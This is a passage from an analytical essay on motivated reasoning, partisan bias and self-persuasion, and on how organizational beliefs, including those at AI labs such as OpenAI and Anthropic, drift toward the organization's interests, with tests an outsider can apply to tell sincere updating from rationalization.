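A simpler test is whether beliefs rise or fall on average. Augenblick and Rabin tried it on simulated people who responded correctly to evidence but started at 60% when they should have started at 50%. The test detected a problem only 11% of the time with ten complete histories of belief, and 52% of the time with 100. The simulated people had no motives. Their beliefs drifted predictably because the evidence was correcting a mistaken starting point, so even a detectable drift may not be due to self-interest.

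### Motivated reasoning as an extra term

Taking the logarithm of the odds turns the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition. In this form, Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, models motivated reasoning by adding one more term:

new log-odds = old log-odds + log(likelihood ratio) + motive

The motive term depends on how much more attractive one conclusion is than the other and on how easily that attraction sways the person. It is zero for a perfectly rational person.

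Suppose someone thinks a claim is 30% likely, which is a log-odds of about −0.85, and would like it to be true. They receive evidence that is equally probable whether the claim is true or false, so its log likelihood ratio is zero. If the motive term is 0.8, their log-odds rise to about −0.05 and their belief rises to about 49%. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2.2 would have moved an unbiased person just as far, so an observer who knew only the beliefs before and after could not tell whether motive or evidence had caused the change.

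The same motive distorts the response to the safety test. A lab that wants its model to be safe raises its confidence to 77% after a pass, when 60% was warranted, and lowers it only to 28% after a failure, when 15% was warranted. Its average confidence after the test is 44%, so an outsider who knew about the motive could predict that the lab would become more confident.

Strong evidence still outweighs motivated reasoning. If a result is 100 times more likely from an unsafe model than from a safe one, an unbiased lab's confidence that the model is safe falls from 30% to 0.4% and the motivated lab's falls to 0.9%, so both should abandon the release. Motivated reasoning therefore distorts judgment most when the evidence is weak or ambiguous. In Thaler's model, the bias also applies each time news arrives, so three uninformative reports in a row would raise the motivated lab's confidence from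 30% to about 83%.

### Thaler's experiment

The motive term is hard to measure because people usually already believe what they would like to be true. Thaler got around this by sending people messages from which a rational person would learn nothing about the sender.

In June 2018, Thaler asked American online workers factual questions with numerical answers, mostly on political subjects. In one question, he told them that the US murder and manslaughter rate was 54 per million people in 2008, before Barack Obama became president, and asked for the rate in 2016, which was 53. He assumed that Republicans would want the answer to be high and Democrats would want it to be low.

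Participants guessed a number they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message that the true answer was greater than their guess, or that it was less. The message came either from "True News", which was always right, or from "Fake News", which was always wrong. Participants judged how likely the message was to be from True News, and accurate answers raised their chance of winning a $10 bonus.

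Someone who thinks the answer is equally likely to be above or below their guess should expect either source to send "greater than" half the time. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the message gives no evidence about which source sent it, and a rational person would trust "greater than" and "less than" equally.

The 987 people who passed Thaler's checks did not respond this way. Those who preferred one party thought messages favoring it were 9.1 percentage points more likely to be true than messages against it. The gap appeared on eight of the nine political topics and was wider among stronger partisans. Trust in messages on neutral subjects, such as the latitude of the center of the United States, fell between trust in favorable and unfavorable political messages. People also put more trust in messages saying they had outperformed others in the experiment. Thaler repeated the experiment a year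 later with new participants and confirmed the main results.

On political topics, participants also trusted Fake News about 6 points more than True News. The model explains this as a result of wishful thinking. If it has already made someone's guess too high, True News will say the answer is lower, while Fake News will say it is higher still, which they would prefer to hear. Participants who could revise their guesses were also more likely to follow a message that took them further from the average guess. People's guesses can therefore move further apart even when the news gives them no good reason to.

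Thaler considered whether participants were only showing support for their party. If so, they would have slanted their first guesses and then had no reason to shift further in the same direction, but they did. He also found no sign that they had misreported their first guesses to earn more.

The bias was real but modest. The average ratings imply a motive term of roughly 0.2 in either direction, which would raise a belief from 30% to only about 34%. A lab's leaders may have much stronger motives than people answering an online survey, but their evidence is more informative than Thaler's messages. We can't tell from his experiment which difference matters more.

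Thaler found that the size of the bias varied little with education or income. *Bayesian or biased?* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) compared people's political beliefs with an explicit Bayesian standard. More analytic thinkers came closer to that standard, and there was little evidence that analytic ability magnified political bias.

### The objection from observational equivalence

Thaler needed such an artificial setup because most real disagreements have an innocent explanation. Druckman and McGrath raised this problem in 2019, and Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, applied it to the standard experiments. The argument has four premises:

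1. How far a piece of news should move a rational person depends on what they already believed and how much they trust its source.
2. People with different interests often differ in both respects before the news arrives.
3. They can therefore react differently to the same news and all be rational.
4. People who reason from their interests would show the same differences.

If all four are true, reactions that line up with people's interests do not show that the interests caused them. This is observational equivalence, where two explanations predict the same behavior, so we cannot tell from the behavior which one is correct.

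Even trust in a source can rationally depend on what someone already believes. Suppose two people think a newspaper is equally likely to be perfectly reliable or no better than a coin toss. One is 90% sure that a product is safe, and the other is only 10% sure. When the newspaper reports that the product is safe, the first person should raise their estimate that it is reliable to 64%, and the second should lower theirs to 17%. Each is sensibly judging the newspaper by the plausibility of what it printed. Thaler asked each person for a guess at the midpoint of their beliefs to remove this effect.

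Tappin and colleagues argue that the two standard experiments fail to distinguish motivated reasoning from rational updating. In one, researchers describe studies that are identical except that the conclusion is either welcome or unwelcome. In the other, they attribute the same information to a friendly or a hostile political source. Both designs change people's motivation, but they also change other things that affect reasoning. People often already had grounds to believe the welcome conclusion, and they may have good reason to trust the friendly source.

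The objection has some force when applied to AI companies. A lab's executives may find a safety test more convincing than critics do because they know more about how the staff ran it. People who thought the technology could be made safe were also probably more willing to join a lab. Insiders could therefore be more optimistic than critics even if nobody at the lab had thought about money.

### Evidence that can separate the explanations

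The argument shows only that some kinds of evidence cannot detect motivated reasoning, not that it is rare. Experimenters can remove the differences in knowledge by assigning loyalties at random. Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski did this in a 2026 study of over 600 Americans, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?* They gave participants a fake personality test and randomly assigned them to Team Spain, Team Greece or no team. Participants then judged statements such as "Spain has produced more Nobel Prize winners than Greece". They more readily accepted statements that favored their own team, although they had no special knowledge to justify the difference.

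*Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* (Little and Nunnari, 2025) used more realistic information and varied its order. Under Bayes' rule, the order in which a person receives evidence should not affect their final belief. But if a motive affects how people read evidence, their final belief should depend on whether they acquire the motive before or after reading it.

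In their first study, 1,500 Democrats and Republicans considered real ballot propositions. They learned which party's politicians supported each proposition either before or after reading a reason to vote for or against it. Participants tended to follow their party and found reasons that matched their existing views more persuasive. People who reason from their loyalties would do the same. But the order of the information made no detectable difference, so their behavior is also consistent with simply trusting their own party's judgment.

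In the second study, Little and Nunnari assigned each participant a side to argue for. When participants learned their side only after reading the information, those arguing for a proposition were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for it than those arguing against. When they knew their side from the start, the difference was nearly 12%. Order can affect memory for other reasons, but the contrast between the two studies suggests that having to defend a position biases people more than belonging to a party does. Executives regularly have to defend their companies' positions to investors and regulators, so the second study is probably the better guide to their behavior.

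Outsiders can't randomly assign a lab's interests, but they can sometimes find out whether its staff assessed the evidence before or after learning which answer the company needed. An assessment made before the need arose is harder to attribute to that need.

A prediction made before the test can also help. The motivated lab moved from 30% to 77% if its model passed the test, and to 28% if it failed. A rational lab could react the same way only if it had put the chance of a pass at about 4%, because the average of its two possible later beliefs, weighted by how likely it thought each result was, must equal its starting 30%. If it had put that chance at one in three, the two reactions could not both be rational. Since an outsider will see only one result, the lab would have to say beforehand how likely each result was and what it would conclude from either one.

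None of this would detect a lab that started with a convenient belief and then responded correctly to everything it learned. Little and Nunnari point out that almost no experiment could detect this form of motivated reasoning, because the person updates exactly as a rational person with the same starting belief would. They consider it less harmful in the long term, since people who start with different beliefs will converge as evidence accumulates, but a lab may have to decide whether to release a model long before that happens.

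## How sincere beliefs come to follow an organization's interests

A company's beliefs can drift toward its interests because its people change their minds or because others with different views replace them. Neither requires anyone to lie. Experiments have shown how individuals come to believe what suits them, although some of the best-known effects shrank when other researchers repeated the work. There is less evidence on whole organizations, and much of it is theory or particular episodes, such as the departures of safety researchers from OpenAI.

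### Selective search and uneven scrutiny

The psychologist Ziva Kunda argued in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), a review of earlier experiments, that people cannot believe whatever they like. They try to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer, and they accept the conclusion they want only if they find enough support for it. Their wishes affect which memories and arguments they look for, yet they feel they have reasoned honestly.

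In one of Kunda's experiments, students read an article that linked caffeine to a serious disease in women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little. Experience, such as years of drinking coffee without coming to harm, doesn't explain the difference, because men who consumed a lot of caffeine had the same experience but, with nothing to fear from the conclusion, were no more skeptical than other men.

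People also check unwelcome evidence more carefully. In *Motivated Skepticism* (1992), Peter Ditto and David Lopez gave students a paper strip that supposedly tested their saliva for an enzyme. The strip never changed color. Students told this was a bad sign waited longer before accepting the result, and more of them repeated the test.

A lab can treat a safety test in the same way. In the earlier example, a lab thought its model was 30% likely to be safe and used a test that two-thirds of safe models and 19% of unsafe ones pass. Suppose the model fails, the engineers blame a fault in the test, and the model passes on a second run. If they count only the pass, they raise their confidence to 60%. If the two runs are independent and the first was sound, the correct figure is 38%. A lab that reruns every failed test once will also pass 34% of unsafe models rather than 19%. Engineers often have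 good reason to suspect a faulty test, but looking for faults only after a failure biases the results.

### Judgments of fairness in a lawsuit

The best-known experiments on self-serving judgment use a lawsuit over a road accident. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and Camerer put 94 participants into pairs. One played a motorcyclist suing for $100,000, and the other played the driver. Both read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case. Each guessed what a judge had awarded, with a small bonus for accuracy, and said what settlement a neutral person would find fair. They then had half an hour to settle, and delay cost both money.

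Some pairs learned their roles before they read the testimony, and the others only after reading it and making both judgments. Everyone had the same stake in the negotiation, so the two groups differed only in whether they knew their side while reading. The lecture slides *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) explain that the design is based on the idea that it is easier to process information in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate afterwards.

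Of the pairs that knew their roles first, 28% failed to settle, compared with 6% of the others. Knowing the roles first also had large effects on what the two sides believed. According to a comparison of such studies in *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2022), it widened the gap between their guesses about the judge by 0.93 standard deviations and the gap between their ideas of a fair settlement by 1.09.

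*Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) repeated the experiment and again found that pairs settled less often when they knew their roles first. The two gaps widened less than in the original, by 0.39 and 0.65 standard deviations, and a Bayesian analysis favored the hypothesis of no effect on settlement. Hippel and Hoeppner still considered the replication successful because the results were in the same direction as the original ones. They also found that the way participants weighed the legal arguments explained the whole effect on settlement, which fits Kunda's account.

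Professional negotiators may do something similar. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) describes a field study that asked teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania which other districts they considered comparable. Each side's judgments of fairness favored its own interests, and the bias was linked to strikes. Autor notes in his slides that this was not an experiment and that the negotiators may have answered strategically. AI labs also have to choose whom to compare themselves with. A lab that spends more on safety than its rivals, but far less than the nuclear industry, will find the comparison with its rivals more comfortable.

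A role can distort judgment even when a person has nothing to gain from it. *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann, 2020) studied 391 law students who argued a real insider-trading case in class. Their instructor had randomly assigned them to represent the government, represent the defendant or act as judge. Afterwards, over 50% of the government's lawyers predicted that the government would win, compared with under 20% of the defendant's, and the judges fell in between. Most of the students had known their side for only about 40 minutes.

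Random assignment rules out differences in prior knowledge, but Spamann still avoids the term "motivated reasoning" because other researchers have found that the bias persists after the role ends, when people no longer have a motive to favor one side. People may just be trying to fit the evidence into a coherent story, starting from the side they were assigned. If so, a lab could not remove the bias by paying its safety staff a fixed salary instead of shares, because they would still spend their days on the lab's side of the argument.

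### Attempts to correct the bias

Warnings do not seem to help much. Spamann reminded half the students in some classes that they should now answer as neutral observers, and the reminder had no detectable effect. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, report that people who learned about the bias before negotiating expected it in their opponents but seemed to think they were immune themselves.

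Another remedy looked far more promising. Babcock and colleagues asked business students in the same road-accident case to list the weaknesses of their own side before they negotiated. Only 4% of these pairs failed to settle, compared with 35% of pairs who made no list. The average gap between the two sides' predictions fell from about $22,000 to under $5,000. However, the experiment included only 49 pairs.

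Later tests of the remedy had mixed results. In *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, Stark and Milyavsky (2019) tried it on 468 students from 12 American law schools. It reduced bias in the students' predictions of what a court would do, but not in their judgments of what was fair. Stark and Milyavsky also report that other researchers tried it on practicing lawyers with real cases and could not reproduce the benefit. Those researchers suggested that lawyers resist correction because they have more invested in real cases.

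A lab that requires a written case against each release is using a version of this remedy. The law students' results suggest that writing this case might improve the staff's forecasts of what will go wrong more than their judgment of how much risk the lab can fairly impose on others.

### Advocates who persuade themselves

Lab leaders spend much of their time persuading investors, regulators and recruits. Experiments had long shown that people who argue for a position move toward it, but most of those experiments used novices in artificial settings. Schwardmann and colleagues surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries on 19 motions at four international debating tournaments, where sides are assigned at random and the debaters are skilled and want to win.

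Each debater learned the motion and which side they would argue, prepared for 15 minutes, and answered questions just before the debate began. For a motion regretting freedom of movement in the European Union, for example, they estimated the chance that more than 35% of British respondents to a survey saw more disadvantages than advantages in the Schengen Area, Europe's passport-free travel zone. They also estimated the chance that their side would win most of the debates in other rooms, where their own skill could not affect the result. Accurate answers improved their chance of winning a cash prize.

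Debaters rated facts that helped their side as more likely to be true than their opponents did, by an average of 7.2 percentage points. The gap in confidence about the other rooms was 5.9 points. How they divided a donation between charities showed no significant effect before the debate and a small one afterwards. The average effect across the three measures was about a fifth of the average in laboratory studies.

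The shift was small but hard to remove. Hearing the other side's arguments for an hour did not reliably narrow the gaps, although the debaters could list more of those arguments afterwards. Raising the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 made no clear difference. Most of the effect on factual beliefs remained the next day. More experienced debaters showed about half as much bias in their factual beliefs, but just as much in their confidence.

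Schwardmann and colleagues traced part of the effect to preparation. Debaters had thought of more arguments for their own side and did not correct for this when they judged the motion. The researchers also found that debaters whose beliefs happened to match their assigned side scored higher. Believing a case may therefore make someone better at arguing it. If so, a company that promotes its most persuasive people will tend to promote those who believe its case.

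Both sides in the debates seem to have moved about equally, so each debater shifted by around 3.6 points. That would reverse only a close decision. Executives argue for their companies for years rather than 15 minutes, and nobody knows whether the effect accumulates over that time. Unlike the debaters, they also chose their side.

### Financial advisers who followed their own bad advice

Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2021), in *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors*, used records from two Canadian firms to test whether advisers who profit from bad advice know that it is bad. The advisers earned commissions on the investment funds they sold, and critics of the industry suspected them of recommending expensive funds for that reason. The records covered almost 500,000 clients between 1999 and 2013 and showed how most of the advisers invested their own money.

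The advisers bought much the same kinds of funds for themselves as for their clients. Their own funds charged an average of 2.44% a year, and their clients' funds charged 2.35%. After fees, both groups earned about 3 percentage points a year less than comparable market benchmarks.

Linnainmaa and colleagues found reasons to doubt that advisers bought bad funds for their own accounts to win clients' trust. More than 400 advisers left the business during the study period, and those who kept their accounts went on buying expensive, actively managed funds after they had no clients to impress. Advisers would also have earned about 0.75 percentage points more a year by copying their clients' portfolios exactly, so they were not secretly keeping the better investments for themselves.

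This is good evidence that the advisers were sincere, but it doesn't show that commissions had changed anyone's mind. Some advisers had been clients before they joined the industry, and their investing habits hardly changed when they started giving advice. Advisers who preferred expensive funds seem to have done so already. The two firms did little to screen for this preference, since the advisers ran their own businesses under the firm's brand. Linnainmaa and colleagues suggest that other firms might respond to bad incentives by hiring people who will sincerely give expensive advice.

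The financial industry had some stake in a finding that clears advisers of dishonesty. Previtero disclosed that five financial institutions had supplied data and C$55,000 in research support to his university, and Linnainmaa disclosed that he was a partner in an investment firm. Readers can examine their published methods with these interests in mind.

### How turnover changes a company's beliefs

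Staff turnover can change the prevailing view at a company without changing anyone's mind. Suppose that a lab has 100 employees, and that half think its next model is too dangerous to release while half think it is safe enough. Thirty of those who think it is too dangerous leave, and the lab replaces them with people who think it is safe enough. The share of employees who think the model is too dangerous has fallen from 50% to 20%, yet the 70 who stayed believe what they believed before.

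The selection can be mild and unintentional. Suppose 20% of the people who hold view A leave each year because they are uncomfortable, compared with 10% of those who hold view B, and the lab hires equally from both camps. View A's share falls from 50% to about 41% in five years and eventually settles at 33%. Growth can also reduce view A's share, even if nobody leaves. If the original lab expands to 1,000 people and a fifth of the new recruits hold view A, its share falls to 23%.

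Labs have ordinary reasons to recruit this way. An offer of shares appeals more to people who expect the company to succeed, and someone who thinks the product should not exist is unlikely to apply for a job building it. Managers also like to promote colleagues who support the strategy. Promotion matters most for policy because a few executives make the decisions.

To separate persuasion from turnover, an outsider would need to follow the same people over time. If those who stayed changed their views, evidence or interest persuaded them; if they did not, turnover explains the change in the organization's views.

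### Bénabou's model of collective denial

The turnover example treats each person's belief as independent of everyone else's. In *Groupthink* (2013), the economist Roland Bénabou modeled how colleagues can draw each other into denial or keep each other realistic. The people in his model receive bad news about a shared project and can either accept it or explain it away. Accepting it helps them make better decisions, but it also makes them dread what is coming.

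In a simplified version, suppose that facing the facts gives an employee a benefit of 3 because it lets them prepare, that dread harms them by half of the loss they expect, and that denial removes the dread. If their colleagues face the facts and cut back the project, the expected loss is 2 and the harm from dread is 1, so the employee does better to face the facts too. If their colleagues continue the project, the expected loss is 10 and the harm from dread is 5, which exceeds the benefit of facing the facts, so the employee is better off in denial.

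The same company, with the same people and evidence, can therefore settle into general realism or general denial. Denial spreads when it makes matters worse for everyone else, because they then have more to dread. When colleagues' persistence reduces the loss instead, the truth is easier to face, so denial by some discourages it in others. Bénabou also showed that beliefs tend to spread downward in a hierarchy, because employees depend more on their leaders' decisions than leaders depend on any one employee's.

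In his model, before any bad news arrives, everyone may benefit from a rule that protects people who report it. Once it has arrived, those in denial would rather silence them. An organization that wants to hear bad news therefore has to bind itself in advance, for example by giving outside evaluators access that managers cannot later withdraw.

Bénabou illustrated the theory with cases such as Enron and NASA's space shuttle disasters, but cases chosen because they ended badly cannot show how common collective denial is. The model also fits AI labs imperfectly, because it assumes that people's fortunes are tied to the group, and a well-known AI researcher can move to a rival within weeks. Someone who can leave has less need to deny bad news. But if it is mainly the realists who leave, the company will have fewer of them.

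### Departures from OpenAI

Dario Amodei was OpenAI's vice president of research when he left at the end of 2020. He and several colleagues who left around the same time founded Anthropic in 2021. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Amodei denied that they had left over Microsoft's investment or because they objected to selling AI. He said that he had worked on commercial products himself and that the disagreement was about how to go about it. He thought that arguing with someone else's vision was unproductive and that it was better to pursue your own.

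On that account, the people who disagreed sorted themselves into two companies, and nobody at either one had to be persuaded. The sorting affects Anthropic as much as OpenAI. Anthropic's founders believed that developers who worried about safety should build the most powerful models themselves, and people who think nobody should build them have little reason to apply. Anthropic's staff broadly agree that the company's existence is good for the world, but their agreement is weak evidence that it is, since people who disagree are less likely to work there.

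OpenAI lost more safety staff in 2024. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led its team on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, resigned in May, and OpenAI then dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do. Leike soon joined Anthropic. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, followed him there in August to concentrate on safety research, but said that a lack of support for such work at OpenAI was not his reason for leaving.

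In *Fortune*'s *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024), Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that the number of OpenAI staff working on the long-term safety of very powerful AI had fallen from about 30 to 16. Kokotajlo, a researcher, had left that spring because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly. OpenAI answered that it was proud of its safety record. Kokotajlo was a critic, and his estimate does not show what the company's other staff believed. If the figure is roughly right, though, OpenAI lost nearly half of its long-term safety staff within a few months.

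In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

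The three disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how he communicated with METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models, and answered that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The public record does not show which account is right. A company can have a legitimate rule about confidential information and still enforce it more strictly against people who cause trouble. It would help to know how OpenAI had treated similar breaches by employees who were not raising safety concerns. The effect on the remaining staff depends less on OpenAI's motive than on what they think it was. Three dismissals barely change the balance of opinion in a company with thousands of employees, but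 if others conclude that speaking to evaluators is dangerous, managers will hear less bad news, even if OpenAI's account is true.

### Whether the belief came first

People who believe what suits their company may simply have held that belief already and joined, or founded, a company that fit it. Spamann raises the same possibility about practicing lawyers, whose confidence in their clients may partly reflect which clients they chose to represent.

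Some of the evidence on OpenAI supports this explanation. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes a message that Altman wrote in 2015. He thought that humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Labs still use this argument to justify building what they consider dangerous. Altman made it before he had a lab to defend, but he was already pitching the project to Musk. The early date rules out OpenAI's revenue as the cause of his belief, but his hopes for the project could still have shaped it.

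Even Altman's colleagues were unsure of his motives. In September 2017, Brockman and Sutskever wrote to him that they had not been able to fully trust his judgment during their negotiations over the company's future. They asked whether artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most tasks) was "truly" his primary motivation, and how it connected to his political goals. They also told Musk that his actions suggested he wanted control, although he said he did not. Outsiders should not expect to settle such questions from interviews when two co-founders could not settle them by working with the people involved.

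Prior belief better explains why a lab's staff agree with its original positions than why they accept reversals. Someone who joined because they believed in a policy has no obvious reason to welcome its opposite. Either new people brought in the new view or existing staff changed their minds. Turnover cannot explain Altman's statements about advertising and licensing, because he led OpenAI before and after both reversals. If he believed what he said each time, he changed his mind, and that change still needs explaining.

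A survey could help by asking employees how dangerous they think their lab's work is and how much their shares are worth, preferably before they join, while they work there and after they leave. No published survey appears to have done this. The largest surveys of AI researchers' views on risk have sampled people who had published academic papers, so they cannot show whether lab employees' opinions follow the value of their shares. We cannot say how much of the optimism inside labs is due to selection and how much to motivated reasoning without a before-and-after record like the one in the Canadian study.

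### The interests of critics

Critics of the labs have interests too. A researcher who leaves one lab for another may own shares in a competitor. Musk sued OpenAI while running a rival. Safety organizations depend on donors who think AI is dangerous, and writers who predict catastrophe attract readers. People who argue in public that AI is a grave threat are also advocates, and in the debating tournaments, debaters on both sides persuaded themselves about equally.

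An organization's interests can also support opposite claims. A lab might play down a danger to avoid regulation, or play it up to make its product seem powerful. If an outsider would have blamed self-interest either way, the lab's choice is no evidence of self-interest.

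## Eight tests an outsider can apply

An outsider can't observe what a lab's leaders believe, but can look for facts that are more likely if the leaders updated their beliefs than if they rationalized or invented a pretext. Nobody has measured how often such facts appear under each explanation at AI labs, so the outsider has to judge the likelihood ratios. Eight tests can help make those judgments explicit.

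### Timing

An outsider can check whether the evidence or the commercial need came first, because evidence can't change a belief before it arrives. Suppose a lab says that a study persuaded it that advertising does no harm. If the lab hired a sales team in March and the study appeared in May, the study did not cause the decision, although it may since have become the real basis of the belief. If the lab changed its policy within weeks of reading the study and ran short of money only a year later, commercial need is a poor explanation for the change.

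In most real cases, the order of events is less clear. Executives can see a funding gap coming long before outsiders do, so a change of position that seems to come before the need for money may be a response to a forecast of it. Sometimes the evidence for the change is also the news that the work will cost more, as in OpenAI's 2017 emails. The order of events then has a likelihood ratio close to 1, meaning it barely helps an outsider tell belief change from rationalization.

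A lab can also game this test, because it chooses when to announce a change and can usually find a recent study to cite. The dates of contracts, job advertisements and internal projects are harder to arrange than the date of a blog post.

### Private record

Internal emails, minutes and sworn testimony show whether people gave each other the same reason they gave the public. A mismatch is strong evidence of pretext, but a match doesn't rule out rationalization, because people who have persuaded themselves will write the same thing in private.

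Suppose updating, motivated belief and pretext each start with a probability of one third. Suppose also that the private reason would match the public one 90% of the time under updating or motivated belief, but only 30% of the time under pretext. A match then cuts the probability of pretext to 14% and raises the other two to 43% each, so it doesn't help distinguish updating from motivated belief.

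It also matters who wrote a document and who chose to release it. After American house prices collapsed in 2007–2009, lawsuits against banks turned up emails in which staff dismissed mortgage investments as garbage. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) notes that most of these emails came from people who worked on issuing the investments, and few came from top executives. Lawyers look for the most damaging messages, so a few such emails are weak evidence of what most of the staff thought. Executives who expect a lawsuit can also put reassuring words in an email and have the frank conversation by phone.

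### Cost

Wishful thinking is a poor explanation for a view that hurts the person who holds it. If a lab decides that its best-selling model is unsafe and withdraws it, evidence probably drove the decision. Inferring self-interest from a profitable change is much weaker, because plenty of true beliefs are profitable. If 60% of the changes driven by evidence and 90% of those driven by interest were profitable, learning that a change was profitable would lower the odds that evidence drove it by only a third.

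Some apparent sacrifices benefit those who make them. A licensing rule that is expensive for a large lab may ruin its smaller rivals, so the large lab could gain by supporting it. A company may also make a sacrifice that doesn't affect its chief executive personally, or publicize a small sacrifice to win trust for something larger. A sacrifice is the strongest evidence of sincere belief when people bear it personally and have no audience to impress.

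### What mortgage managers did with their own homes

Cheng and colleagues found a way to observe such personal costs. Before the crash, banks had bundled home loans into securities and sold them to investors, and many people later suspected that the bankers had known a collapse was coming. The researchers reasoned that bankers who expected one would have protected their own homes, which are usually a large part of a person's wealth. They used homes as evidence rather than the bankers' shares in their employers, because loyalty can influence whether people hold those shares.

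They sampled 400 mid-level managers from the attendance list of a 2006 industry conference, with extra people from the firms most associated with the crisis, and used public records to trace the homes each manager had bought and sold. For comparison, they did the same for 400 stock analysts who did not cover homebuilders and 400 lawyers who did not practice real estate law. The analysts were a useful control because they worked for similar firms and their incomes also rose during the boom.

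Managers who knew about the bubble should have sold homes in 2004–2006, or at least avoided buying more. In 2005 the managers made about 12 purchases of a second or more expensive home per 100 homeowners, compared with 7 among the analysts and 8 among the lawyers. The gap with the analysts remained after Cheng and colleagues adjusted for age and for whether people already owned several homes. The gap with the lawyers was not statistically significant. The managers also did not sell noticeably more often than the other groups before the crash.

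The gap in purchases between managers and analysts was wider in Southern California, where prices had risen much faster than in New York. From 2000 to 2010, both groups did worse than if they had kept their original homes, and the managers fell short by 2.7 percentage points more than the analysts. Managers who issued the securities, and so had the most to hide, did worse with their own homes than managers who invested in the securities.

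Cheng and colleagues also checked whether the managers knew the danger but had other reasons to buy. Rising bonuses might have tempted them, but people who expected the bonuses to end should have bought cheaper homes relative to their incomes. The managers did not clearly do this, although the income data were noisy. They might have planned to leave the losses to their lenders, but they borrowed about the same share of the price as the analysts. The study had no data on the managers' other investments, so it could not rule out that some bet against housing elsewhere.

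The study is good evidence that the average manager was not hiding a belief that prices would crash. As with the Canadian financial advisers, people who sold a bad product seem to have trusted it enough to invest their own money. But their purchases don't show why they were so optimistic. Cheng and colleagues accept that even someone who weighed all the available information rationally might have missed the bubble. Because the finding is about the average manager, a minority may still have known a crash was coming, including the people who wrote the damaging emails.

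Outsiders could look for similar conduct at AI labs. If executives describe a chatbot as safe for children, it would help to know whether their own children use it. The executives' shares in the lab are a poorer guide to what they believe, because they may keep shares out of loyalty, and employees of a private company often cannot sell when they like.

### Consistency

People usually state their reasons in general terms, so a reason given for one decision usually applies to others. If a lab keeps its methods secret because they could help criminals, the same concern should make it careful about selling the finished model to anonymous customers. Someone who adopted the reason only to defend the secrecy, rather than because they believed it, may ignore it when it would reduce sales.

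The two cases may differ in a way that a critic has missed, or different executives may have made the two decisions. Anyone who searches a large company's record for long enough will find an apparent contradiction. Labs can avoid the test by wording a reason so narrowly that it covers only one case, or by giving no reasons at all. A lab that publishes its reasoning therefore faces criticism that a silent lab escapes.

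### Altman's argument about chips

In February 2023, Altman set out OpenAI's strategy in *Planning for AGI and beyond*. He argued that a slower "takeoff", the passage from the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) to much more powerful successors, would be easier to make safe. He also argued that reaching AGI sooner would probably make the takeoff slower, because there would be "less of a compute overhang". The journalist Garrison Lovely quoted this second argument against him in *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy* (2024).

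A compute overhang is a stock of chips much larger than developers currently know how to use fully. Suppose the first AGI needs 100,000 chips. If its developers can get a million, they can expand it tenfold before they have to wait for factories to make more, and if they can get ten million, they can expand it a hundredfold. On this argument, the world should reach AGI while chips are still scarce.

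Meanwhile, Altman was trying to make chips less scarce. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman is fundraising for a network of AI chips* (Ludlow, Bass and colleagues, January 2024) reported that he was seeking billions of dollars for a global network of chip factories. He had been working on the project before OpenAI's board briefly dismissed him in November 2023, so he began it no more than nine months after the essay. In February, the *Wall Street Journal* cited unnamed sources who put the sum at up to $7 trillion, which was 13 times the world's chip sales in 2023 by Fortune's (2024) calculation.

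Lovely argued that these plans contradicted the essay. More chips would bring AGI sooner and make the takeoff faster, the danger Altman had said he wanted to avoid. Lovely doubted that Altman would raise $7 trillion, but calculated that even 1% of it would nearly double the previous year's spending on chip-making equipment. Lovely wrote that if Altman had changed his mind about overhangs, it would be good to hear about it from him.

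Altman told Lex Fridman in March 2024 that he had never said he was raising $7 trillion, but that he did want heavy investment "to make a lot more compute" (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Sam Altman*). About five minutes later, he repeated that an early start with a slow takeoff was the safest combination. Fridman did not ask how the two positions fit together.

The best defense is that chips create an overhang only if they sit unused. If companies put each new chip to work as soon as it leaves the factory, AI improves steadily and people have time to adapt, as Altman wanted. Demand seems to have absorbed the supply. In September 2025, at a data center under construction in Texas, Altman said that everything OpenAI was building "still won't be enough to serve even the demand of ChatGPT", as Fortune (2025) reported. He had also written only that the leading developers might at some point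 need to agree on limits to the growth of compute for new models, which is not a promise to hold down the supply of chips.

This defense answers the charge of outright contradiction, but it doesn't remove the danger, because a company can take chips from its chatbot and give them to a new AGI. Ten million busy chips would allow the same hundredfold expansion as ten million idle ones, if their owners were willing to interrupt service. Interrupting service is costly, so busy chips are less of an overhang than idle ones, but they are still a partial one.

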